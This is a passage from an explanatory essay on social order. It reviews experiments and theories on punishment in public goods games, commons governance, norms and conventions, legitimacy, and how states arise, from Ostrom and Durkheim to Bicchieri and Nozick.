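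Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, examined how much such design choices matter by running the game with 7,100 people under 360 combinations of group size, number of rounds, cost of punishment and eleven other features. They measured efficiency on a scale from 0, what a group earns if nobody contributes, to 1, what it earns if everybody contributes fully. In the first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had but reduced efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, which repeated each setting 8 to 12 times, efficiency fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that could just about be chance. The effect varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best setting and cut it from 0.72 to 0.40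 in the worst.

The results probably differ from Fehr and Gächter's partly because their players gave little without punishment, which left a lot to gain, whereas these players already gave nearly three quarters. The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether players could talk, as the earlier results of Ostrom and her colleagues would suggest. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk. The price and force of punishment, which many earlier experiments had studied, hardly improved the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics to forecast the results, and the academics did no better than members of the public.

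### Punishing the people who cooperate

Punishment helps a group only if players direct it at free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 students in 16 cities played the partner version of the game. Each token a player spent on punishment removed 3 from the target. Average contributions in eight of the cities were as follows.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
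|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The cities differed only a little in how harshly players punished those who gave less than they did. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, which is punishing people who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens. People contributed less in cities where it was more common.

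Revenge explains some of the punishment of generous members. Players who had received more punishment in one round spent more on punishing generous members in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but the generous members were the obvious suspects. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players may have resented people who made them look stingy, or wanted to earn more than everyone else. Punishment made it easier to get ahead, because each token a player spent on it took 3 from the target.

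Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions work better alongside good courts and police than as a substitute for them. If so, peer punishment would be least useful where courts and police are weakest, which is where it is most needed. But the evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that this correlation cannot show whether low cooperation causes antisocial punishment or the other way round. When that study experimentally varied how many people cooperated, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment.

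The effect of punishment also depends on the task. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found the same damage in the ordinary game in southern Europe. But when the smallest contribution determined what the whole group got, players used sanctions less, and sanctions raised contributions substantially. One free rider ruins the result for everyone in that version, so it may be clearer whom to punish.

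### Choosing to live under sanctions

The players in these experiments could not leave their groups. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which twelve players chose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group with sanctions and one without. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the total equally among its members. They then gave every player another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the player punished. If nobody used sanctions, a player earned 52 tokens in a round when everyone in his group contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

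At first, most players avoided the group with sanctions. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes how a few cooperators joined it, gave a lot and punished free riders harshly, at high cost to themselves. The group then became more profitable than the one without sanctions and drew in more players. By the last round, 93 percent had chosen it. They gave 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, compared with 41.9 in the other group.

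This result came from only 84 people in one laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64 percent of players ended up in the group with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn reliably more than players in the group without them. None of the laboratories was in a city where Herrmann and colleagues had found a great deal of antisocial punishment, so it is unclear whether people in Athens or Muscat would also choose the group with sanctions.

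Gürerk also tested punishment and rewards separately to see which sustained cooperation. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both, but cooperation decayed in a group that could only reward. Cooperators mostly rewarded other cooperators, which did little to change how free riders behaved. When players learned how earlier groups had fared, fewer avoided the punishing group, and that group wasted less on punishment in the early rounds.

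### Anger, reputation and selection between groups

Anger is the most immediate explanation. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine meeting a player who had given 2 while the others gave 14 to 18. They rated their anger at 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their rating was only 3.8 when the others had given 3 to 7, so people seem to judge a contribution against what others gave. People who imagined being the free rider expected the others to be even angrier, at 6.3, which may be why contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible. The answers are hypothetical, but they fit the pattern of punishment in the game.

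Anger at a broken rule is hard to separate from dislike of having less than somebody else. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* reports a game in which one player could steal from another. American players punished both because of the theft and because it left them poorer than the thief. Indian players punished thieves and honest partners about equally unless the theft left the victim with less than the thief.

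Punishers may also gain a good reputation. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) found that people entrusted more money to players who had paid to punish selfishness towards somebody else, and that these players did return more. Reputation cannot directly explain Fehr and Gächter's results, because nobody in their games learned who had punished whom. The players may have brought habits from everyday life, where others are usually watching. But they were not simply following habit, because they also responded to their situation, with partners contributing more than strangers.

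None of this explains why a willingness to punish would survive if punishers always end up worse off than people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Robert Boyd and three colleagues argued in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003) that selection between groups could preserve it. A cooperator who never punishes does better than a punisher only when there is somebody to punish. In a group where almost nobody cheats, the difference is tiny, so even a modest advantage of orderly groups over disorderly ones can outweigh it. Something similar happened in Gürerk's experiment, although there the successful group grew because people moved to it, without needing to destroy its rival.

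Selection between groups also matters because punishment can sustain any rule, useful or not, as Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in their 1992 article *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose a group of ten has a rule that everyone must throw away 5 tokens in every round. Each member spends 1 token to take 3 from anyone who breaks the rule, and does the same to anyone who fails to punish. A lone rule-breaker saves 5 tokens but loses 27 to the other nine. Someone who refuses to help punish him saves 1 token and loses far more. Everybody therefore obeys a pointless rule, so nobody has to pay to punish anyone. The calculation would be the same if the rule were to put 5 tokens into a common pot, or to persecute a minority.

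Punishing those who don't punish therefore solves the second-order problem once the practice is established, but it gives no reason to expect that the rule being enforced is a good one. As with the folk theorem, something else has to determine which rule a group ends up with. This solution also doesn't explain how the practice starts, since the first punisher in a group of rule-breakers would have to punish everyone else without help.

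### Paying someone else to punish

People can avoid some of these difficulties by paying an enforcer in advance, which is called pool punishment. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund et al., 2010) compares it with peer punishment in a model where people copy whoever is doing well. Peer punishment is cheaper when everyone behaves, because a guard must be paid even when there is no one to punish. In the four-player game, people who all contribute and never need to punish earn 32 tokens each, while those who each pay 1 token per round for a guard earn 31.

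But peer punishment can weaken unnoticed. When nobody is breaking the rule, people who would punish a breach look exactly like people who wouldn't, so the second kind can become common. If a free rider then turns up, nobody stops him. Under pool punishment, people pay for a guard, and failure to pay is visible in every round, even when nobody breaks the rule, so the guard can punish it. In the model, pool punishment does better than peer punishment if it also penalizes those who do not pay for it, and worse otherwise. Sigmund and colleagues describe pool punishment as giving up efficiency for stability.

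In an experiment by Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012), most people chose the punishment pool when it also punished those who had contributed to the common good but not to enforcement, so they accepted something like a compulsory tax for the police. Gürerk instead let a team leader choose between rewards and penalties. Almost all leaders began with rewards, but cooperation under rewards eventually collapsed and most leaders switched to penalties.

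An enforcer who can punish people for not paying him has considerable power over them, but in these studies he has no chance to abuse it. Herrmann and colleagues see antisocial punishment as another reason modern societies leave punishment to the state, which leaves the problem of how to keep the state from abusing that power.

### The cows of Törbel

Ostrom had also looked for enforcement outside the laboratory, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compared long-lived common-pool resources with others that had failed. One of her main examples, taken from the anthropologist Robert Netting, was Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. Families owned their fields and hay meadows but shared the summer pastures on the mountain, the forests and some other land. In 1483 the villagers signed articles to regulate this common land, and outsiders who bought property in Törbel got no right to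 use it.

To prevent overgrazing, a rule of 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. Each family's winter hay came from its own meadows, so the rule tied its use of the commons to a limited supply that was easy to check. The villagers counted each family's cows on the way up and used the same count to set its share of the summer's cheese.

A local official fined anyone who exceeded their quota of cows and kept half of the fine, so he could profit from enforcing the rule even if he felt no anger or public spirit. Paying an enforcer this way gives him a reason to invent offences, but it was hard to claim an extra cow that nobody else had seen. Cattle owners also met every year to discuss the rules and elect officials.

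Ostrom's Japanese cases show more clearly how penalties rise. Villages hired guards to patrol the common forests and meadows, and a guard could settle a minor offence by demanding some money or saké. For more serious offences, he took the illegal harvest and the offender's tools or horse, and the offender had to pay the village to get his property back. A village could ostracize a persistent offender and finally banish him. Ostrom thought that mild first penalties worked because most people will follow a rule as long as others do. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures his neighbours that somebody is watching, but a harsh fine for a single lapse in a bad year may turn him against the rules altogether.

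She summarized what the lasting cases had in common in eight design principles:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and everyone knows who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or answerable to them.
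5. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organizations handle local matters within larger ones.

The boundaries matter because nobody will maintain a pasture for strangers to graze. As the seventh principle implies, these villages governed their pastures under larger authorities that mostly left them alone, so they were not in Hobbes's natural condition.

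The principles have held up fairly well. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found that most of the evidence supported the principles, though they recommended splitting three of them in two. Studies of this kind cannot easily establish cause, because villagers who already trust each other may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to save their forest. Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) provided better evidence on monitoring in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, which reported randomized trials in six countries. On average, communities that received help to monitor their water or forests used somewhat less of them. The trials tested only one of the eight principles, over a much shorter time than Törbel's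 five centuries.

### Does anyone punish like this in daily life?

The officials of Törbel and the Japanese guards were paid, unlike a student who spends her own money to punish a stranger. In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that there was little evidence of such punishment outside the laboratory. In the small societies that anthropologists have described, people mostly gossip about, mock or avoid an offender, which takes little effort or risk. When punishment is riskier, they usually act together. Experiments may have made punishing others unusually safe and convenient.

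The everyday equivalent of a laboratory fine might be scolding a neighbour for treating somebody badly. *Local norms of cheating and the cultural evolution of crime and punishment* makes this comparison in a study of two urban neighbourhoods. In *Norm Enforcement in the City*, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis (2012) looked for similar rebukes in the main underground station in Athens. Actors dropped litter or blocked the left side of an escalator in front of other passengers. Some passengers rebuked them, but most did not.

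In the laboratory, people punish large offences more than small ones. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a later field experiment in which strangers were no more likely to confront a serious offender, or to refuse him help afterwards, than a minor one. People were more afraid that a serious offender would retaliate. Most laboratory games remove much of this fear by hiding the punisher's identity.

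*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Catherine Molho and colleagues, 2020) draws on 1,507 offences that 257 people reported encountering in their everyday lives. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim or had more power than the offender, and more likely to gossip about the offender if the offence was serious or they had less power.

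## Do people follow rules from belief or because others follow them?

Punishment in daily life seems to be fairly rare and mostly mild, yet most people keep most rules. Sociologists have traditionally explained this by people's belief in the rules, while many philosophers and economists think that expecting others to keep the rules is enough. As long as nothing changes, both accounts predict the same behavior. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what people expect of each other or remove their other reasons to obey.

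### Durkheim and Parsons

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim set out the sociological answer in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), largely in reply to Herbert Spencer, who thought modern society rested more and more on contracts between people seeking their own advantage. Durkheim argued that every contract depends on rules the parties never agreed on. Two merchants who settle the price of a cargo of wool probably don't discuss who bears the loss if the ship sinks, so contract law decides it. Contract law also determines which agreements count, since a promise made at knifepoint is not binding. The rule that people must keep their contracts cannot itself come from a contract, because that contract would need an earlier rule to make it binding.

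Durkheim thought self-interest was too changeable to hold people together. Where people are governed by self-interest alone, he wrote, "each self finds itself in relation to the other on a war footing". According to the encyclopedia entry *social order*, he thought shared beliefs held pre-industrial societies together, while in industrial societies moral restraint develops because people depend on each other's specialized work.

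Parsons argued more generally that if people simply choose the most efficient means to their ends, force and fraud will often be the best means available, and that economists had ruled them out only by assumption. He also thought Hobbes's solution was inconsistent, because Hobbes's people pursue their immediate advantage until they make the covenant, when they suddenly see the whole situation and act for the long run. Parsons proposed instead that people acquire common values as they grow up, and that these values shape what they want as well as how they pursue it. Someone who has made a rule his own in this way ("internalized" it) doesn't weigh up whether to rob his neighbour. He also wants other people's approval, which he gets by doing what they expect.

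The American sociologist Dennis Wrong attacked this answer in *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* (1961). He argued that it removed Hobbes's question instead of answering it. A bee that could think would never ask how order in the hive is possible, because it could not imagine a hive without order. If norms shaped people that completely, it would be hard to explain revolutions, or why anyone ever feels forced by society to do something.

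Wrong objected mainly to how sociologists used the word "internalize", which they had borrowed from Sigmund Freud. In Freud's theory, a person who has internalized a norm will feel guilty if he breaks it, but he may still break it. People who always obey may even suffer the most guilt, while someone who gives in to temptation and then confesses may feel quite at ease. Freud also believed that many people, perhaps most, refrain from wrongdoing only when they fear being caught. Wrong concluded that people are social but not entirely socialized.

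In a later book, *The Problem of Order: What Unites and Divides Society* (1994), he argued that a theory has to explain both order and conflict. The sociologist David Lockwood had reached a similar view of the field in 1992. According to the entry *social order*, Lockwood argued that Durkheim's followers have to use Marx's concepts of power and material interests to explain how order breaks down. He also argued that Marxists, who think order rests on one class's power over another, have to bring in shared beliefs to explain why capitalist societies last.

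Wrong's book gives a simple example of order, in a passage reproduced by the blogger michaelgheller. The sociologist Robert Merton used to tell his students to consider the miracle that they were all there. Everyone in the room had correctly predicted what everyone else would do, week after week. Students don't need a deep attachment to a timetable to turn up on time, as long as they want to attend the class and expect the others at the same hour.

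### Conventions

The American philosopher David Lewis defined this kind of order precisely in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a regularity in people's behaviour is a convention if nearly everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the left meets the definition, and so does using a particular word for a particular thing.

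Lewis wanted to show that people can have a convention without agreeing on it, since language is itself conventional and people could hardly have used language to agree on it. One of his examples is a telephone call that gets cut off. If both people ring back, both find the line engaged, and if both wait, nothing happens. If the original caller rang back last time, both have a reason to expect the same again. That expectation gives the caller a reason to ring and the other person a reason to wait, and the precedent grows stronger each time this works.

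The article *Social Norms* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the expectations behind such equilibria as self-fulfilling. It also points out that many norms are inefficient and widely unpopular, and that even useful norms usually did not arise because they were useful. This makes sense if each person conforms only because the others do.

In the telephone example, the two people want the same thing. The British economist Robert Sugden extended the idea to people who want to take things from each other, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). In the hawk-dove game from the opening section, the prize was worth 4, the loser of a fight suffered an injury worth −6, and nothing determined who should yield. Suppose that one player already holds the prize when the two meet, and that people follow the rule "fight if you hold it, yield if you don't".

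| Your position | What the other player does | If you fight | If you yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| You hold the prize | Yields | 4 | 2 |
| The other player holds it | Fights | −1 | 0 |

The holder does better by fighting and the challenger does better by yielding, so the rule is an equilibrium. There are no fights, and players who are holders half the time average 2, three times what they get by choosing at random. Neither player has to believe the holder deserves the prize.

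The rule can also hold when a challenger is unsure whether the holder will fight. If the challenger thinks the holder will fight with probability *h*, fighting is worth 4 − 5*h* to him on average and yielding is worth 2 − 2*h*, so he yields whenever *h* is above two thirds.

But the opposite rule, that the holder gives way, is also an equilibrium. Sugden thought possession usually wins because it is easy to see and because people already associate holders with the things they hold. Such a rule may also be very unequal. Someone who is the holder in only one meeting out of ten averages 0.4, while the people he meets average 3.6, yet he would do even worse by challenging them. The rule also works only if fights do enough harm relative to the prize. When the prize is worth 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the challenger fights too, and holding the prize no longer deters him. Sugden argued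 that a convention can become a moral rule because people who rely on it resent those who break it.

### Norms that depend on expectations

The prisoner's dilemma is harder, because each player gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri dealt with this case in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). According to a review of her later book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she treats norms as rules that people have a conditional preference to follow. For a social norm, a person must expect enough others to follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think he ought to follow it (a normative expectation).

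Wrong noted in 1961 that sociologists used "expect" to mean both "predict" and "demand", as when England "expects" every man to do his duty. He suggested that people may come to demand conduct that they at first only predicted.

A norm of this kind turns a cooperation problem into a coordination problem. Suppose a person who accepts a norm of honesty feels guilty about cheating an honest partner, which lowers their payoff by 3, but feels no guilt if the partner cheats too. Breaking the agreement alone is then worth 2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are unchanged. The result is the assurance game from the opening section, in which people who expect others to cheat will still cheat.

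Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from private morality by changing people's expectations about what others do and approve of, then seeing whether their conduct changes. Someone who would keep his promises even if nobody else did and nobody minded is following a personal moral rule, while someone who would stop is following a social norm. In 2009, she and Erte Xiao tried this with people who could share money with a stranger. How much people gave depended both on what they were told others had done and on what they were told others approved of. When the two conflicted, people mostly followed what others had done.

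### Law as a guide to what others will do

Hobbes saw law as the command of someone who could punish disobedience. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, object that theories of law usually assume either a government that can impose penalties or people who want to obey. Theories that assume a government can't explain order where no government exists, and those that assume a desire to obey don't explain where it comes from.

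In 2012 they published a model that needs neither. A seller deals with two customers who care nothing about each other. Suppose each pays 10 in advance for goods that are worth 12 to her and cost the seller 5 to supply. Occasionally he can save the 5 by sending one of them something worthless. If his discount factor is 0.6, losing one customer for the next period costs him 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is less than he saves by cheating. Losing both costs him 6, which is more. A boycott therefore deters him only if the customer he treated well joins it.

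The customers must also agree on what counts as cheating. A late delivery may be useless to one and barely matter to the other, and neither can observe the other's business. The model of the law merchant described earlier avoids this problem by assuming that everyone classifies conduct in the same way. Hadfield and Weingast instead add an institution, such as village elders or a merchants' guild, that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It has no enforcement power, but the customers and the seller can use its past decisions to predict how it will rule on a new case. The customers therefore know when to boycott, and the seller knows what will provoke a boycott.

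The customer who was not cheated joins the boycott because the others would otherwise conclude that she no longer finds the public rule worth supporting. Nobody would then expect another boycott, and the seller would cheat her at his next opportunity. Suppose he has an opportunity to cheat her in one period out of ten. A purchase is then worth 0.8 to her on average if nothing deters him and 2 if he never cheats. With the same discount factor, joining is worthwhile for her if the public rule condemns at least 44 percent of the acts she regards as cheating. That percentage must be somewhat higher if she isn't sure what the other customer will do.

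The customer would therefore stop helping to enforce a rule that ignored most of her complaints. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why legal rules tend to be general, stable and open to new kinds of complaint. Their argument is weak in that it relies on each of the two customers being indispensable. Among a thousand customers, one who kept buying would hardly be noticed, so the second-order free-rider problem could return.

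In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu applies similar reasoning to countries that do have governments. He argues that a new law is only ink on paper and does not change what anyone is physically able to do. A driver slows down because he expects a police officer to fine him. The officer fines speeding drivers because she expects trouble from her superior if she doesn't, and the superior expects trouble from someone else in turn. They could all have behaved the same way without the law, so its effect must come from changing what each expects of the others. If people don't expect officials to act on a law, it has no effect, as with many laws in countries with weak governments. Hobbes's sovereign also depends on what people expect of one another.

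Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler tested part of this idea in 2005 with a hawk-dove game. When a third party publicly pointed to one of the two peaceful outcomes, players chose it more often, although the third party could not reward or punish them. This only shows that a statement with no force behind it can change behavior when people badly want to avoid a clash. It doesn't show the same for a tax law, which requires something people would rather not do even if everyone else does it.

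### Waiting at a red light

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested how many people obey a rule when breaking it carries no penalty and harms nobody. The 14,034 participants, mostly American online workers, were alone and anonymous. Each moved a circle across a screen, stopping at a red traffic light on the way. They started with $1 and lost 5 cents per second. They read that they would earn most by going as fast as possible, but also that the rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds.

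Seventy percent of people waited at the traffic light. The share was 58 percent among those who first had to answer questions about what each choice would earn them. When Gächter and colleagues replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, 60 percent waited, so a habit learned in real traffic cannot explain much of the result.

These people may still have been thinking about what others would do or approve of. Gächter and colleagues therefore asked two more groups of about 160 people each to decide in advance whether they would wait under each of five levels of disapproval or compliance by others.

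| Response | As more people disapprove of breaking the rule | As more people follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always waited | 19% | 20% |
| Never waited | 29% | 34% |
| Waited once the level was high enough | 30% | 31% |
| No consistent pattern | 22% | 15% |

The fifth of participants who always waited are the best candidates for the kind of person Parsons described, who follows rules out of belief in them. Nearly a third behaved as Bicchieri would predict, following the rule if others did, and about another third behaved like the self-interested people in economics textbooks.

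Average compliance rose from 28.5 percent when hardly anyone else followed the rule to 56 percent when nearly everyone did. This suggests that compliance might decay if people could watch each other. Suppose compliance rises in a straight line between those two figures as more of the others comply. If people expect 60 percent of others to comply, 46 percent of them will. If they then expect 46 percent, 41 percent will, and repeating this brings compliance to a stable level of about 38 percent.

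In another version, participants saw the recorded moves of up to six earlier players. Seeing others follow the rule made no clear difference, but in groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered compliance by about 8 percentage points, from 77 percent. When all six broke the rule, 55 percent of participants still waited. Bad examples therefore influenced participants more than good ones did. But participants saw the earlier players only once, so the experiment cannot show whether compliance would have kept falling.

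Giving people ordinary reasons to follow the rule made less difference than one might expect. In a further series, 55 percent of people waited when waiting affected only their own earnings. When breaking the rule also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61 percent waited. Adding a 10 percent chance that rule-breakers would lose all their earnings brought the figure to 62 percent, and a 90 percent chance brought it to 78 percent.

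Gächter and colleagues conclude that people have an intrinsic respect for rules and that social order may depend on it where sanctions are weak. Their experiment supports the first claim, but it is weaker evidence of how much people will give up to follow a rule. Waiting cost them only about 50 cents, and someone may give that up to please an experimenter and still cheat on his taxes. The rule was also pointless, and people may respect a rule more when they can see a reason for it, or less when following it means doing something they think is wrong.

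### Legitimacy

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke laws against things like speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and the courts. People who thought these authorities legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience, reported breaking the law less often. Their views on whether the conduct was morally wrong mattered even more, and the perceived risk of being caught mattered less. Whether people thought the authorities legitimate depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts used fair procedures, and less on whether they had won or lost.

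Legitimacy resembles Parsons's internalized values, but it doesn't require people to internalize each rule. A person who accepts an authority's right to make rules can follow a new rule the day after it is passed, without having grown up with it or even agreeing with it.

However, Tyler relied on what people said about themselves. People who break the law may decide afterwards that the police are unfair, and a law-abiding upbringing may produce both respect for the courts and careful driving. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed later research in 2017 and found no convincing evidence that treating people more fairly causes them to obey the law more. Experiments at police roadside checks have had mixed results even for attitudes. In Queensland, drivers thought better of the police after officers followed a script designed to show fairness and respect, but a similar trial in Scotland slightly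 lowered trust in the police.

### How a minority overturns a convention

If people keep a rule only because others do, a determined minority should be able to overturn it. Damon Centola and three colleagues tested this in 2018 with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players never saw the whole group, but each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who all kept using the same new name, whatever anyone else did. When the confederates made up at least about a quarter of the group, most of the others adopted their name. Smaller minorities had little lasting effect.

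A quarter is enough probably because people judge from a few recent meetings. If they judged by the whole group, they would match less often with the new name until half the group had changed. Suppose that everyone except the confederates uses whichever name most of their last three partners used. If a quarter of the group are confederates, 16 percent of the others will have met at least two of them and will switch. People now hear the new name more often, so 31 percent of the others use it next, then 47, 65 and 83 percent, until everyone does. If only a tenth are confederates, the change stops when about 7 percent of the others have switched. The tipping point in this simplified version is 11 percent. It rises to about 17 percent if people remember five partners, and gets closer to a half with longer memories.

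The figure of a quarter is therefore not universal. It also comes from a task in which nobody cared which name the group settled on. A convention that favours one side, like possession in the hawk-dove game, gives the people it favours a reason to resist change, and people who think a rule is right won't drop it just because their last few partners did. The experiment shows how quickly order can change when it rests on expectations alone, but not how many of a society's rules rest on expectations alone.

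### Rule-followers and opportunists

Some scholars conclude that a theory of social order needs both kinds of motive. Hartmut Kliemt, in *Is Rational Choice Theory Sufficient to Explain the Coming About of Social Order?*, argues that rational choice theory alone cannot explain how social order arises, because it assumes that people look only at the consequences of each act and leaves out rule-following. The philosopher Bernd Lahno describes the person such a theory assumes as a pure opportunist, who takes every opportunity as soon as it occurs, never acts from habit or custom, and conforms to a norm only when it suits her interests.

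If people follow rules only when others can punish violations, Basu's police officer will take bribes whenever nobody is looking. Somebody must therefore watch her, and somebody else must watch that person. The watchers can keep each other in line if each has enough to lose from the others, as in a repeated game, but each one's conduct has to be visible to somebody with a reason to act. A few officials who do their job even when nobody is watching would make this system much easier to sustain.

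Frank Hindriks makes a related case for combining theories that treat institutions as equilibria with theories that treat them as rules. Equilibrium theories explain behaviour by people's preferences and expectations. Hindriks thinks these theories also need to include rules, partly to explain how a norm can motivate people when there are no sanctions.

An invented society of 100 people shows how the two motives can support each other. Twenty people always keep a rule, 30 keep it if at least 20 percent of people do, 20 keep it if at least half do, and 30 never keep it. Even if everyone starts out expecting nobody else to keep the rule, the first 20 are enough for the next 30 to join, and those 50 are enough for 20 more, so compliance reaches 70 percent. If five of the first 20 become people who never keep the rule, compliance in an already orderly society falls only to 65 percent. But if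 a war or a collapse of government then destroys people's trust in each other, only the remaining 15 will keep the rule, which is too few for anyone else to join. Committed rule-followers may therefore matter most when order has to be rebuilt, and a society could lose many of them without noticing.

It is less clear how the two motives combine within one person. Some theories hold that a strong enough norm makes people stop considering their own interests. *When Do People Follow Norms and When Do They Pursue Their Interests?* tested this idea on political protest, where a sense of duty to take part competes with the wish to avoid state repression. It found no threshold beyond which either motive stopped mattering. People who feel a duty to protest still seem to consider the danger, which fits Wrong's view of people better than Parsons's.

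## How does a state arise, and what stops it from preying on its subjects?

An enforcer who is strong enough to punish every rule-breaker can also rob everybody else. The enforcer in Duffy and Kim's experiment could not do this because the rules limited him to a producer's income, but real rulers have no experimenter to limit them. How badly a ruler treats his subjects may depend on how he came to power. Philosophers in Hobbes's tradition trace the state to an agreement among its future subjects, Nozick traced it to competition between sellers of protection, and many historians and social scientists trace it to conquest.

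### Government by agreement

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan started from an anarchy in which people divide their effort between producing, taking and defending. They can all gain by disarming, but nobody will accept less than they already get, so the terms depend on each party's strength under anarchy. In the earlier example of two unequal countries, the productive one ended up with 83 units of butter and the other with 167. Without guns, the productive country could make 400 and the other 100. The less productive country will disarm only if it gets at least 167, so the other must hand over at least 67. A social contract may therefore include tribute, and Buchanan accepted that it might even resemble slavery.

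The parties still need someone to enforce the agreement. Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, model people who can spend their resources on growing corn, guns, or security that protects everyone's property. Guns help a person keep his own corn and take other people's, while security makes stealing harder for everyone, including the person who contributes to it. If people make all these choices at once, nobody spends anything on security. A king who taxes them to fund it can end the conflict completely, but he may then take everything they gain.

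People can do without a king if each first commits resources to security and only then decides how much to spend on guns. Each has a reason to contribute because everyone knows that better security will lead the others to buy fewer guns later. This works only if corn is productive enough for the size of the population. People are then better off than under a king, though their property may still not be perfectly safe. The result depends on people being able to commit themselves in advance, which Hobbes thought they could not do.

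Boyce and Bruner's example from the California gold rush comes closer to such an agreement than most historical cases. In 1848 the territory had no legal basis for mining claims, so miners held meetings, usually set the size of a claim by majority vote, and helped each other keep claim jumpers away. By the end of that year they numbered between 5,000 and 10,000. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, and the system broke down as more miners left protection to others.

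Hume objected in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract* that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. A defender of the contract account can reply that it was meant to identify the terms people would have reason to accept, rather than to describe history. But read that way, the account cannot explain why rulers keep to those terms.

### Competing protection agencies

Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tried to show that a state could arise without anyone agreeing to set one up. People in a state of nature first help each other defend their rights, then pay specialized agencies to do it. Eventually, clients of two agencies quarrel, and each agency supports its own client. If one agency usually wins, the loser's clients move to the winner. If each wins close to its own headquarters, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree on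 a common judge to avoid further fighting. Nozick thought that in nearly all such cases one agency, or one system of agencies under a common judge, would dominate each area.

As in Hirshleifer's anarchy, one side takes over only if fighting is decisive enough. Suppose an agency's strength is proportional to its number of clients, and in each round clients divide between two agencies according to the contest success function. An agency that starts with 60 percent of the clients will have 96 percent after three rounds if the decisiveness parameter *m* is 2, but if *m* is 0.5 its lead shrinks and both agencies survive.

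Nozick's dominant agency then forbids outsiders to enforce their own rights by methods it considers unreliable. He argued that the agency owes them compensation because this leaves them less able to defend themselves, and that it can provide this compensation by protecting them too. At that point it protects everyone in the territory and nobody else may use force without its permission, so it is a minimal state.

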